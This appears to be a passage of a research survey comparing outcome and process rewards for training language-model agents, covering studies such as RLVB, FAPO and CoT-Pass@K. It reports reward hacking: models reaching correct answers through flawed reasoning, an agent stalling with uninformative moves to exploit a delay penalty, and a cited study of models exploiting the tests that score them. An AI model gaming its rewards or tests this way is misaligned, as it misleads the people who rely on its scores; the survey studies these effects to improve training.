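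On ALFWorld, VPR beat the outcome reward by 5.1 points, or about seven of the 134 test games. With five evaluations per model and standard deviations of 2.9 and 1.7, chance in the evaluation alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But only one model was trained with each reward, and a second training run might have given a different result. When Sin and colleagues repeated their own training three times with small changes to the settings, accuracy on one benchmark varied by almost four points.

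The largest gain in score was on WebShop, 9.2 points over the outcome reward. The agents came closer to meeting the request, but no model bought exactly the right product in more than 1.3% of attempts.

The transfer results in *CAST* are better replicated, with three training runs for each game. Agents trained on one game and tested in ALFWorld averaged 37.9%, compared with 30.4% for agents trained without solver scores and 30.2% for the base model. Almost all of the gain from solver scores came from Rush Hour. They raised ALFWorld success by 22.8 points for agents trained on that game, compared with a rise of 1.1 points for Sokoban and a fall of 1.3 for Minesweeper. The Rush Hour agents trained without solver scores did unusually badly in ALFWorld, at 18.6%, and their performance on Rush Hour itself had also fallen late in training. Part of the apparent transfer may therefore have come from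 solver scores preventing damage during training. On WebShop the gain was more even, at 5.7 to 6.3 points for each game.

### How exact the solver has to be

Training with a poor solver can make a model worse. In the first version of the VPR paper, Yuan and colleagues reduced the Tic-Tac-Toe search from 10,000 simulations to 100. The resulting model scored below the base model at Tic-Tac-Toe and on all seven other benchmarks in that test.

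Random errors did less damage. For the revised version, they trained on Sokoban with a checker that randomly swapped its verdicts on legal moves. VPR reached 28.4% with correct verdicts, 14.6% when one verdict in five was swapped and 16.8% when two in five were. The difference between 14.6% and 16.8% is within the spread between evaluations. Even with two in five swapped, the model scored well above the base model's 5.2%.

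Random swaps still leave approved moves with a higher average reward than other legal moves. With one verdict in five swapped, an approved move earns 0.8 on average and another legal move earns 0.2. With two in five, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. Training over many samples can therefore still favour the better move. A search that is too short is more likely to repeat its mistakes. For instance, it may overrate a move in many similar positions because it has barely examined the one strong reply, and training then repeatedly reinforces that bad move. This would explain the different results, although they come from different games.

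An approximate solver can also work well. Wang and colleagues replaced the exact Rush Hour solver with a neural network that had learned to estimate how good a position is without access to the solver's distances. The resulting agent performed only slightly worse than the one trained with the exact solver. Scoring each step can therefore help even without a verifiable reward. The kind of errors a solver makes seems to matter more than whether it makes any.

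### Scoring a guess by the evidence

Sin and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB, November 2026) to teach agents when to stop gathering evidence and answer. At every turn, the method calculates the posterior, which is how likely each possible answer is given only what the agent has observed.

In the game with four cups, the red cylinder starts with a probability of one quarter under each. Ruling out cup 1 leaves one third for each of the others, and ruling out cup 3 as well leaves one half each for cups 2 and 4. In general, if θ is a possible hidden state, the posterior after a series of actions a and observations o is

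b(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · ∏ p(oₛ | θ, a₁, …, aₛ)

where p₀ is the starting probability and the product covers every observation so far. In these tasks an observation is either possible or impossible in a given state, so the calculation amounts to crossing out states and rescaling the rest.

A program called the teacher uses the posterior to compare answering with looking further. The value of an answer is the logarithm of its chance of being right, multiplied by a discount for time. The value of a lift is the average value of the best choice after seeing what the lift reveals. The teacher also accounts for how often the agent misreads its evidence, and calls for more evidence where the agent's answers are unreliable.

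With two cups left and an agent that reads perfectly, the calculation is short. Answering now has a one-half chance of success, and ln 0.5 is −0.693. Lifting another cup makes the answer certain at the cost of one turn, for which the discount is 0.98, and ln 0.98 is −0.020. Answering is therefore worse by 0.673. The teacher turns this difference into a probability of answering:

1 / (1 + e^(0.673/0.1)) ≈ 0.0012

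The setting of 0.1 makes the teacher give the better option, lifting another cup, a probability of nearly 1. The remaining probability is split equally between naming cup 2 and naming cup 4, at 0.0006 each. The reward is the logarithm of the probability, so it is −7.42 for naming either cup and rounds to 0 for lifting another.

The published scores for four possible turns are:

| Cups the agent lists as possible | Action | Score for the action | Score including the list | Outcome reward |
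|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −0.07 | Not yet known |
| All | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 | −2.64 | Not yet known |
| 2 and 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 | −7.49 | 1 or 0 |
| Only 4 | Name cup 4 | −7.42 | −17.34 | 1 or 0 |

Naming cup 4 scores −7.42 whether or not the cylinder is there. The main version of RLVB bases the reward only on the action's score, though the agent still writes its list of possible answers before acting.

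Training samples many turns from the same point and compares each with the average of the others. Suppose three turns lift a cup and score 0, while one guesses and scores −7.42. Each lift gets an advantage of 0 − (−7.42/3), or +2.47, and the guess gets −7.42. The earlier lifts of cups 1 and 3 are not part of this comparison, so they are not penalised if the run later fails.

Of the two possible mistakes, guessing too early loses the agent several points, whereas taking a step that reveals nothing loses only the time discount, about 0.2 in most tasks. The reward therefore mainly discourages early guesses.

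### Three models on three benchmarks

Sin and colleagues trained three small models that take images as input (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-4B) on HiddenGames, a set of seven tasks that includes the cups game, Minesweeper, and finding which button controls which lamp. They tested the models on 756 new games of the same seven kinds.

The other two benchmarks were not used in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and must identify what the picture shows, usually from eight options. RoboQuest has ten tasks in simulated kitchens, such as weighing parcels to find the odd one out. Its scenes are too open-ended for the simulator to list every possible state, so RoboQuest has no exact posterior.

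The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models:

| Method | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% | n/a |
| Base model that lists possible answers | 28.8% | 20.9% | 38.4% | +3.8 |
| Imitation of the teacher's actions | 28.4% | 17.1% | 38.4% | +2.4 |
| PPO, outcome reward | 24.4% | 12.9% | 24.2% | −5.1 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% | −1.0 |
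| PPO, with a language-model judge of beliefs | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% | +7.9 |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% | +17.1 |

RLVB improved every model on every benchmark by 8 to 33 points, well above the variation of up to four points between training runs. The gains were also much larger than those from imitating the teacher, which is some evidence that a solver is more useful for scoring an agent's own actions than for supplying examples. The judge's method did better than RLVB in only one of the nine comparisons.

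The agent trained with GRPO on the outcome reward gained 2 points on new games of the kinds it had practised and lost between 2 and 3 points on each of the other benchmarks. But it had only 50 updates with 32 runs each, and its success on the training games did not rise. Even after all the updates, 19% to 53% of its groups had no successful run to learn from, which is the shortage of signal that theory predicts when success is rare. These results therefore do not show that a well-trained outcome-rewarded agent would have learned to guess.

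Besides using a different reward from GRPO, RLVB compares turns at the same point and has the teacher sometimes act in the agent's place during data collection, initially half the time. A further experiment suggests that these other differences do not help unless the agent's actions are rewarded. Sin and colleagues kept the same general procedure but rewarded Qwen3-VL-4B only for the accuracy of the list of possible answers it wrote to express its uncertainty. Accuracy was 24.6% on HiddenGames, 14.6% on Pro-Worlds and 19.7% on RoboQuest, compared with 24.5%, 18.2% and 34.0% for the untrained model when it wrote such a list.

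### Learning when to answer

Sin and colleagues treat evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer has a posterior probability of at least 0.95. On RoboQuest, they instead use a list of things the agent must find out before it can know the answer. They measured how often each agent waited for sufficient evidence:

| Benchmark | Base model | RLVB |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 8% | 51% |
| Pro-Worlds | 0.4% | 12% |
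| RoboQuest | 36% | 74% |

These are shares of all episodes, including those that ended in a wrong answer. (The HiddenGames figures cover the five kinds of game that end with an answer, and the RoboQuest figures cover eight of its ten tasks.)

Across the three benchmarks together, 36% to 51% of the base models' correct answers came before the evidence was sufficient. The range was 31% to 55% for GRPO and 17% to 19% for RLVB. An early answer isn't always a wild guess, since the agent may have narrowed the options considerably. Still, RLVB clearly reduced this kind of flawed success while total success rose.

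A more accurate agent might have learned to read its evidence better, to look in better places, or to wait longer before answering. To separate these explanations, Sin and colleagues grouped answers by how much evidence the agent had when it gave them. An agent's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy at each level of evidence, weighted by the share of episodes that end at that level. The gain in accuracy can therefore be split into a part from having more evidence when answering and a part from answering more accurately with the same amount of evidence.

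| Benchmark | Gain from having more evidence | Gain at the same level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | +26.7 | −8.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | +15.8 | −2.8 |
| RoboQuest | +31.8 | +0.3 |

The trained agent improved only because it answered later, when it had more evidence. At the same level of evidence, it was no more accurate than the base model, and on HiddenGames it was less accurate.

It didn't gather that evidence more skilfully either. From the same positions in HiddenGames, the agent's first step raised the probability of the correct answer by 14.8 percentage points on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. The two chose one of the teacher's preferred steps about equally often. Success rose most in games where almost any step helps. It went from 35.0% to 69.8% on the cups, where lifting a random new cup is as good as following the teacher, and from 7.4% to 58.4% on the lamps.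 In Minesweeper, where the choice of cell matters a lot, success fell from 1.3% to 0.2%.

Training mainly made the agent more likely to act on its own stated uncertainty. When the evidence was insufficient and its list still had several possible answers, the trained agent answered on 0.1% to 2.2% of turns, down from as much as 68% before training. In Nelson and Narens's terms, control improved far more than monitoring.

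The agent learned to vary its number of extra steps by task. On the tabletop games, which include the cups and lamps, it took about three steps, close to the teacher's average of 2.5. On Pro-Worlds, it used around 30 of the 35 moves allowed. This flexibility probably helped the habit transfer to new benchmarks. But the agent decided when to stop based on its own reading of the evidence, and that reading was often wrong. On the tabletop games, once it had narrowed its list to one answer, it gave that answer on about 79% of turns, whether or not the evidence had settled the question.

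As the models waited longer before answering, wrong answers given despite sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes to 10–15%, a weakness that guessing had hidden. Rewarding the right decision about stopping did little to teach the two Qwen3-VL models to read the images in the lamp task. Before training, they had never reached sufficient evidence there. Afterwards they did so regularly, but then answered correctly only 48% and 33% of the time.

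In a game of searching rooms for a key, Qwen3.5-4B also learned to delay its decision by turning on the spot, which revealed nothing but carried only a small penalty. The posterior was exact, so the problem lay in how the reward penalised delay. Sin and colleagues tried three changes to the reward, including a cap on the score for such steps. The share of steps that added evidence in HiddenGames rose from 21% to 28%. Accuracy changed by +1.6 points on HiddenGames, −0.2 on Pro-Worlds and +2.9 on RoboQuest, and only the RoboQuest change was statistically significant.

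### What the simulator must know

Both methods need a simulator with the truth about the task built in. For Sudoku this means the solution, and for Sokoban the full consequences of every move. The checkers for Minesweeper and the cups need the set of possible hidden states and what the agent would observe in each. They can then score an action without using the actual location of the mine or cylinder, so they can reward a reasonable guess that fails and withhold reward from a careless one that succeeds.

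The list of possible states can become very large. A 6 × 6 Minesweeper board with six mines already has 1,947,792 layouts. For a real website or code repository, nobody can list all the possible states or say how likely each observation would be. RoboQuest shows that a habit learned with exact posteriors can carry over to an environment without them, but the reward could not be computed there.

Yuan and colleagues tried training without a solver on τ²-bench, a later version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A stronger language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, suggested three actions at each turn, and the student, Qwen3-8B, earned a reward if its action matched one of them. A program compared tool calls, but a language model compared messages, so the reward was not fully verifiable.

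On 23 airline tasks kept out of training, success was 46.4%, against 34.8% with an outcome reward and 26.1% without reinforcement learning. On 53 retail tasks, the figures were 55.3%, 43.4% and 41.5%. In telecoms, a domain absent from training, average success was 22.5%, compared with 20.2% for the untrained student, but the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 7.0% to 4.4%. The stronger model had also seen the reference solution and scoring criteria for each training task, so even this version needed correct answers written in advance.

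## Training experiments on flawed successes: penalised, kept or made on purpose

The experiments with labels and solvers changed the reward for many kinds of step at once, so they can't show how much harm flawed successes do by themselves. A more direct test is to change only the reward for flawed successes, or to put bad reasoning into the training data on purpose. Researchers have done both, but almost entirely with mathematics problems, mazes and puzzles, where the model writes a single solution and never acts in an environment. The flaw is nearly always a faulty step in that written solution.

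### Penalising flawed successes in mathematics

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, count a solution as flawed if its final answer is right but at least one step is logically invalid. They used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to check solutions by three other models, and it found invalid steps in 20 to 40% of the solutions with right answers.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training about 30% of its correct solutions were flawed. A separate comparison had suggested this share would fall, because flaws were common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved.

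In a first trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed successes the same reward as failures. The model ended up scoring higher on the AIME 2024 competition problems than one trained with the outcome reward, but it improved more slowly at first. To see why, suppose that in a group of eight attempts, two reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the other six fail. An outcome reward gives each success an advantage of +1.73. If the two successes count as failures, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Early in training, a flawed success may be the best attempt available, and it may contain much of a good solution.

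The final method, FAPO (Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization), therefore gives 1 for a sound success, 0 for a flawed success and −1 for a failure. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual:

| Eight attempts | Reward | Sound success | Flawed success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | FAPO | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
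| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | Outcome only | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 sound, 2 flawed, 2 wrong | FAPO | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |

In the first group, FAPO still encourages a flawed success, though much less than a sound one, and in the second it discourages the flawed success. FAPO starts discouraging flawed successes when sound successes outnumber failures, because the group's mean reward then rises above zero, regardless of how many flawed successes there are. FAPO also still distinguishes sound successes from flawed ones when every attempt succeeds. With six sound successes and two flawed ones, an outcome reward gives every attempt an advantage of zero, while FAPO gives +0.58 to the sound ones and −1.73 to the flawed ones.

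### The detector and its false alarms

Running Qwen3-32B on every solution would slow training too much, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter detector on 85,000 solutions that the larger model had labelled. The detector earned a reward for each correct verdict, but lost part of that reward if it put the error in the wrong place. On a test set of solutions with correct answers, it found 91.4% of the flawed ones, and 87.5% of its flags were right. The same model before this training found 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of its flags were right. Models like it often flagged minor issues, such as an unsimplified fraction.

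A false alarm can make training discourage a sound solution instead of encouraging it. If the detector wrongly flags one of the four sound solutions in the second group above, that solution's advantage falls from +0.90 to −0.16. False alarms also make up a larger share of flags as the model improves and fewer of its correct solutions are flawed. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of sound solutions, about one flag in nine is false when 30% of correct solutions are flawed, and about half of flags are false when 5% are flawed.

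Even so, FAPO beat the outcome reward on all six tests of a 32-billion-parameter model:

| 32B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, outcome reward | 38.9 | 29.5 | 85.0 | 72.8 | 28.6 | 51.0 |
| Score, FAPO | 42.4 | 33.5 | 91.6 | 74.6 | 33.6 | 53.1 |
| Flawed share of successes, outcome reward | 15.5% | 10.9% | n/a | n/a | n/a | 45.7% |
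| Flawed share of successes, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | n/a | n/a | n/a | 42.0% |

Training used only mathematics problems, so the five-point gain on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is some evidence that the training also helps on unfamiliar types of task. The share of flawed successes hardly changed on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where guessing is easy.

Qwen3-32B counted the flaws in the table and had also labelled the detector's training data, so the model trained with FAPO may partly have learned to avoid the errors that Qwen3-32B detects. People also read 60 solutions with correct answers from each model, 20 per test. They found flaws in 15 from the model trained with the outcome reward and 9 from the model trained with FAPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

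A reduction in flawed reasoning may explain only part of the higher scores, because FAPO also lets the model learn from groups in which every attempt succeeds, and the detector passes on some of the larger model's judgement. Accurate flags seem to matter, since training with the overcritical detector gave worse results. Heavier penalties also raised scores. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 32.1 when a flawed success earned the full reward of 1, and 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6 as that reward fell to 1/3, 0 and −1/3 (rewards calculated from the paper's formula).

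The detector looks for the earliest error, so it may flag a solution that makes a slip and then corrects it. Late in training, FAPO's solutions became shorter as the model relied less on correcting itself. That is probably fine in mathematics, but an agent often has to recover from mistakes it could not have foreseen, and the same rule might discourage it from doing so. Ding and colleagues leave agents to future work.

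### Whether outcome rewards favour sound reasoning anyway

Flawed reasoning might become rarer without any penalty, because much of it leads to wrong answers. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this starts early in training.

Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. When K is large, a base model often catches up with its trained version, which led some researchers to conclude that reinforcement learning only helps a model find solutions it could already produce. But more attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. In one AIME problem, the corners of a rhombus lie on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The base model wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square, placed the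 crossing point away from the origin, and still got the correct answer, 480.

Wen and colleagues therefore introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both its answer and its written reasoning (its "chain of thought") are correct. If D out of G attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. Pass@K uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of D. For the eight attempts with 2 sound, 2 flawed and 4 wrong, Pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 46%.

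Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on outcomes alone, and had an 8-billion-parameter language model judge each solution's reasoning three times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K but stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires sound reasoning, even with 1,024 attempts. The difference was smaller on easier tests. On Minerva, which has many physics problems, training brought no improvement. When they repeated the training themselves, sound solutions to AIME 2024 problems were already noticeably more common after 20 steps.

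Their explanation is a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely. GRPO discouraged guessing in the cup game for the same reason.

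The theorem does not protect against every flaw. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome reward can reinforce any biases or false beliefs in the base model that lead to correct answers. They also note that the theorem covers training and does not guarantee generalisation.

### How far the two findings conflict

Ding and colleagues found that outcome rewards did not change the share of successes that were flawed, while Wen and colleagues found that such rewards favour sound reasoning. Both can be true of the same model. Suppose 100 attempts before training include 28 sound successes, 12 flawed successes and 60 failures with bad reasoning, and 100 attempts after training include 63, 27 and 10. Sound reasoning has more than doubled, and unsound reasoning has fallen from 72 attempts to 37. But flawed successes have also more than doubled, and they still make up 30% of all successes. Within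 a group, an outcome reward gives sound and flawed successes the same advantage, so it does not directly change the ratio between them.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are fairly consistent with this. After 400 steps, their model answered most of its training questions correctly nearly every time. But on the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers. An outcome reward can't improve the reasoning on a question once every attempt at it succeeds.

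Wen and colleagues saw the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rise during training, while Ding and colleagues saw almost no change. The two groups used different base models and different judges, and either could explain this smaller disagreement. A rise is possible in principle because a model uses the same habits on many questions, so a bad habit that happens to work on one may fail on several others and lose credit there.

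Both groups relied on language models to recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested the judge from Wen and colleagues' study and two larger ones. They took 720 solutions with correct answers and used a program to make small changes to them. The table shows how often each judge accepted the reasoning:

| Version of the solution | Original judge | Qwen3.6 | V4-Flash |
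|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| One number in the reasoning changed | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| Only the final answer changed | 71% | 34% | 18% |
| Same wrong answer put in throughout | 62% | 54% | 25% |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The two larger judges accepted a wrong answer more often when the reasoning agreed with it, whereas carefully checking the mathematics would have the opposite effect.

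Taşaltı and colleagues also found that CoT-Pass@K now provides little information beyond Pass@K. With 64 attempts, the two measures differed by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family in the original study, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. Newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for the judges to notice.

This weakens the evidence for sound reasoning but doesn't overturn it. A single altered number in a long solution is easy to miss, and someone might excuse it as a slip. Treating a rhombus as a square is a more serious mistake, and the original judge caught it. Wen and colleagues also read some of the rejected solutions and agreed with the judge. Taşaltı and colleagues did not test FAPO's detector.

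Wen and colleagues also tested directly whether flawed successes are bad training data. They collected solutions from several stages of training, trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate them, and tested the copies on AIME problems. Copies trained on solutions from later stages generally did better, whether or not the judge had found errors in those solutions. A flawed solution from a well-trained model can therefore still be useful for training, perhaps because most of its steps are good.

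### Learning from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went much further and trained models on reasoning unrelated to the problem. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, a record of a search by the A* algorithm, and a correct path. The record has one entry when the search finds a cell and another when it finishes with that cell, each giving the cell's position and estimated costs. A program can check every entry and reject a search that, for example, goes through a wall.

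For some models, the researchers swapped the records so that each maze came with the search of a different one. They trained all the models from scratch, some on mazes without loops and others on grids with randomly placed walls. They then tested the models on new mazes of the same kind and on cave-like mazes, a kind absent from training:

| Training examples | Loop-free training, same kind | Loop-free training, caves | Random-wall training, same kind | Random-wall training, caves |
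|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | n/a | n/a |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Swapped search records | 83.3% | 11.7% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

The path-only model trained only on loop-free mazes, so the last two columns have no result for it. It solved none of the random-wall mazes it was tested on.

The models with swapped records never wrote a valid search, but they did at least as well as the others in all four comparisons. Writing something search-like before the path evidently helped a lot, and its content hardly mattered. Consistency may matter more than content, since in a smaller experiment, swapping some of the records lowered accuracy but swapping nearly all of them raised it again.

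Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models further with GRPO. The random-wall model with correct records rose from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy on its own kind of maze, while the share of its searches that were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The loop-free model also became more accurate, but its validity stayed at about 98%. The theorem about sound reasoning does not rule out the random-wall model's fall in validity, because it assumes that valid reasoning makes a correct answer more likely. The results with swapped records suggest that this assumption may not hold for these mazes.

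### Longer problems need better steps

A 2026 study that shares some of its authors with *Beyond Semantics* found a limit to this effect. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school mathematics problems. In one, the model has to work out how many organs a salt marsh contains from the number of manatees in the marsh and the organs in each manatee. A program knows which quantities each step needs, so it can check the written solution. The researchers trained small models on problems with up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones:

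| Training solutions | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| From other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model with swapped solutions learned almost nothing that worked on the longer problems. Its 81.7% score came mainly from short problems. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven.

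A likely reason is that a model writing about the wrong problem has to do the real calculation internally, which is possible for a few operations but not for twenty. In a maze, the answer is a long path that the model writes one move at a time, so the answer may depend less on the text before it.

However, the solutions did not have to be fully valid. Lightly shuffling them did no harm, although none of them then passed the check. Even when the model was trained on correct solutions, 31.6% of its correct answers on the hardest problems followed an invalid solution. More than half of those invalid solutions had no mistakes in format or arithmetic and failed only because they used the wrong quantities.

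### Recovering from bad examples

Developers often train a model to imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested how much harm bad examples do at that stage. They inserted realistic mistakes into solutions to GSM8K school maths problems. In one solution, the last step should multiply 12 by 3 and divide by 2 to get 18, but the corrupted version multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 72. Some examples kept the wrong answer. In others, the researchers restored the correct answer after the bad reasoning, which made them flawed successes.

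The model had 1 billion parameters, and a problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. After imitation alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct examples and 13.8% when every example was corrupt. GRPO with an outcome reward then raised accuracy to about 60% regardless of the share of corrupt examples. Training on the worst of the 360 corrupted data sets ended with accuracy only 1.8 points below training on the correct one.

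GRPO reached only 35.0% without examples, but eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, raised the final result to 69.3%. Misra and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly teach the layout of a solution and that the model learns the method through reinforcement learning.

These problems were new but of a familiar kind, and the scores count correct answers even when the solution is unsound. An outcome reward could also remove the inserted mistakes easily, because a model that copies them usually gets the wrong answer. The experiment is much weaker evidence about bad methods that usually give the right answer.

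*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that imitating model-written solutions with wrong final answers can improve reasoning more than imitating correct solutions written by people. It attributes this partly to style, since model-written text is closer to what the trained model would write itself. Paraphrasing the human solutions to bring them closer to the model's own writing also helped.

### Whether the written reasoning is what generalises

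If a model can ignore its written reasoning, flaws in that reasoning may not affect its answers on new problems. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's answers depended on its reasoning in 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the reasoning off at each point and checked how likely the model already was to give its final answer. If the answer was just as likely at the start as at the end, the reasoning had made little difference. They also removed the answer from the reasoning and had another model, GPT-4o mini, work it out from what was left, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer.

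Training a 3-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward improved its accuracy, but its reasoning became less important to the answer on 19 of the 40 tasks and less sufficient to reach it on 17. On tasks where importance and sufficiency both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. This fits the results on longer mathematics problems, where the reasoning steps mattered most when the model could not solve the problems without them.

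Yu and colleagues also raised both measures by rewarding them directly, but accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. More informative reasoning therefore did not by itself make the model better at these puzzles. FAPO improved accuracy, but it penalised invalid steps in mathematics, where a wrong step is more likely to affect the answer.

### Flawed actions

None of these experiments trained an agent that has to gather information. A maze or a mathematics problem contains everything the model needs, so the model can sometimes find the answer internally, whatever it writes. In the cup game, the agent cannot work out internally where the cylinder is, so even faultless written reasoning does not help an agent that guesses too early. The results with swapped reasoning therefore offer some reassurance about odd sentences in an agent's reasoning, but very little about careless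 actions.

Rule-breaking may spread even beyond the tasks where a model learned it. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to exploit the tests used to score them and then misbehaved in other settings. Exploiting a test is a flawed success because the model gets the reward by breaking a rule. Success rates on unseen tasks might not reveal the problem, because a model can complete a new task and still behave badly along the way. A detector of invalid steps might also miss it, since a plan to cheat on a test can be logical.

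## Tests on unseen tasks and unseen environments

Success on unseen tasks is nevertheless the main evidence that researchers offer for process rewards. To judge it, we need to know how well agents do on such tasks after training with outcome rewards alone, which depends a great deal on how different the new task is from the training tasks. A kitchen with a different layout is a new instance of a familiar task. Cooling an apple is a new type of task for an agent that has only practised heating and cleaning. A web shop is a new environment, with different commands and observations. Agents trained with outcome rewards cope very well with new instances and less well with new types of task. In new environments they usually gain a few points at most, and sometimes they get worse.

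### New rooms

Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent called Embodied Planner-R1 using only an outcome reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise. They gave no reward for format or individual steps, and they did not train the agent to imitate example runs. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ran the agent five times on each task and compared the runs with each other, much as GRPO does.

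The trained agent completed 99.3% of ALFWorld tasks in rooms it had seen in training and 96.3% in new rooms, an average of 97.8%. The base model completed about 31%. The "unseen environments" are new rooms in the same simulator, with the same six types of task. Fei and colleagues' summary gives the drop in these rooms as 3.66%, but their results show a drop of 3.0 points. On ALFWorld's standard test sets, the scores correspond to one failure in 140 games and five in 134, so chance could explain the difference. In ScienceWorld, the drop was larger, from 83.7% to 76.2%.

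The table sets these results beside those for RLVMR, which rewards labelled steps. All the models have about 7 billion parameters.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ALFWorld, new types of task | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ScienceWorld, new types of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied Planner-R1, success only | 99.3% | 96.3% | n/a | 83.7% | 76.2% | n/a |
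| ETO, in the same study | 84.3% | 79.9% | n/a | 55.1% | 57.3% | n/a |
| RLVMR, labelled steps | 91.4% | 91.8% | 83.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 32.2% |
| GRPO, success only, compared with RLVMR | 77.6% | 77.3% | n/a | 49.1% | 30.1% | 26.6% |
| ETO, compared with RLVMR | 70.3% | 74.2% | n/a | 62.5% | 40.6% | 28.1% |

"New" means different things in different rows. For Embodied Planner-R1, it means rooms absent from training. Fei and colleagues did not hold out any type of task, and they ran ScienceWorld in its easy mode, in which the agent can teleport between rooms and every container is already open. For RLVMR, "new" means level 1, with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The set-up matters a lot, since scores for ETO, the method that learns from expert runs and its own failures, differ by 6 to 17 points between the two comparisons.

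The table therefore can't show that success-only training beats RLVMR, but it does suggest that the GRPO agent in the RLVMR comparison was a weak baseline. Embodied Planner-R1 beats that agent by about 20 points on ALFWorld, more than the difference in set-up seems to explain. RLVMR's 14-point lead over GRPO on familiar types of task may thus be partly due to the GRPO agent performing below what outcome training can achieve.

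Some of what Embodied Planner-R1 learned is specific to the simulator. ALFWorld often puts CDs on dining tables, although most people would expect them in a drawer or on a shelf. When Fei and colleagues asked where a CD was most likely to be, their agent answered correctly, while a model trained to imitate expert runs relied on ordinary expectations. This knowledge helps in new ALFWorld rooms, but in a simulator that kept CDs in drawers, the agent would look in the wrong place first.

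Outcome training also carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks in five environments by how often an untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. After GRPO on the easy ALFWorld tasks alone, the model's success on the hard ones rose from 21.4% to 89.7%. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 94.6%. The improvement was much smaller in SearchQA, where the agent answers factual questions with a search engine. Success on hard questions rose from 10.4% to 21.1% after training on easy ones, and to only 27.0% after training on hard ones.

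### Shorter runs without a reward for brevity

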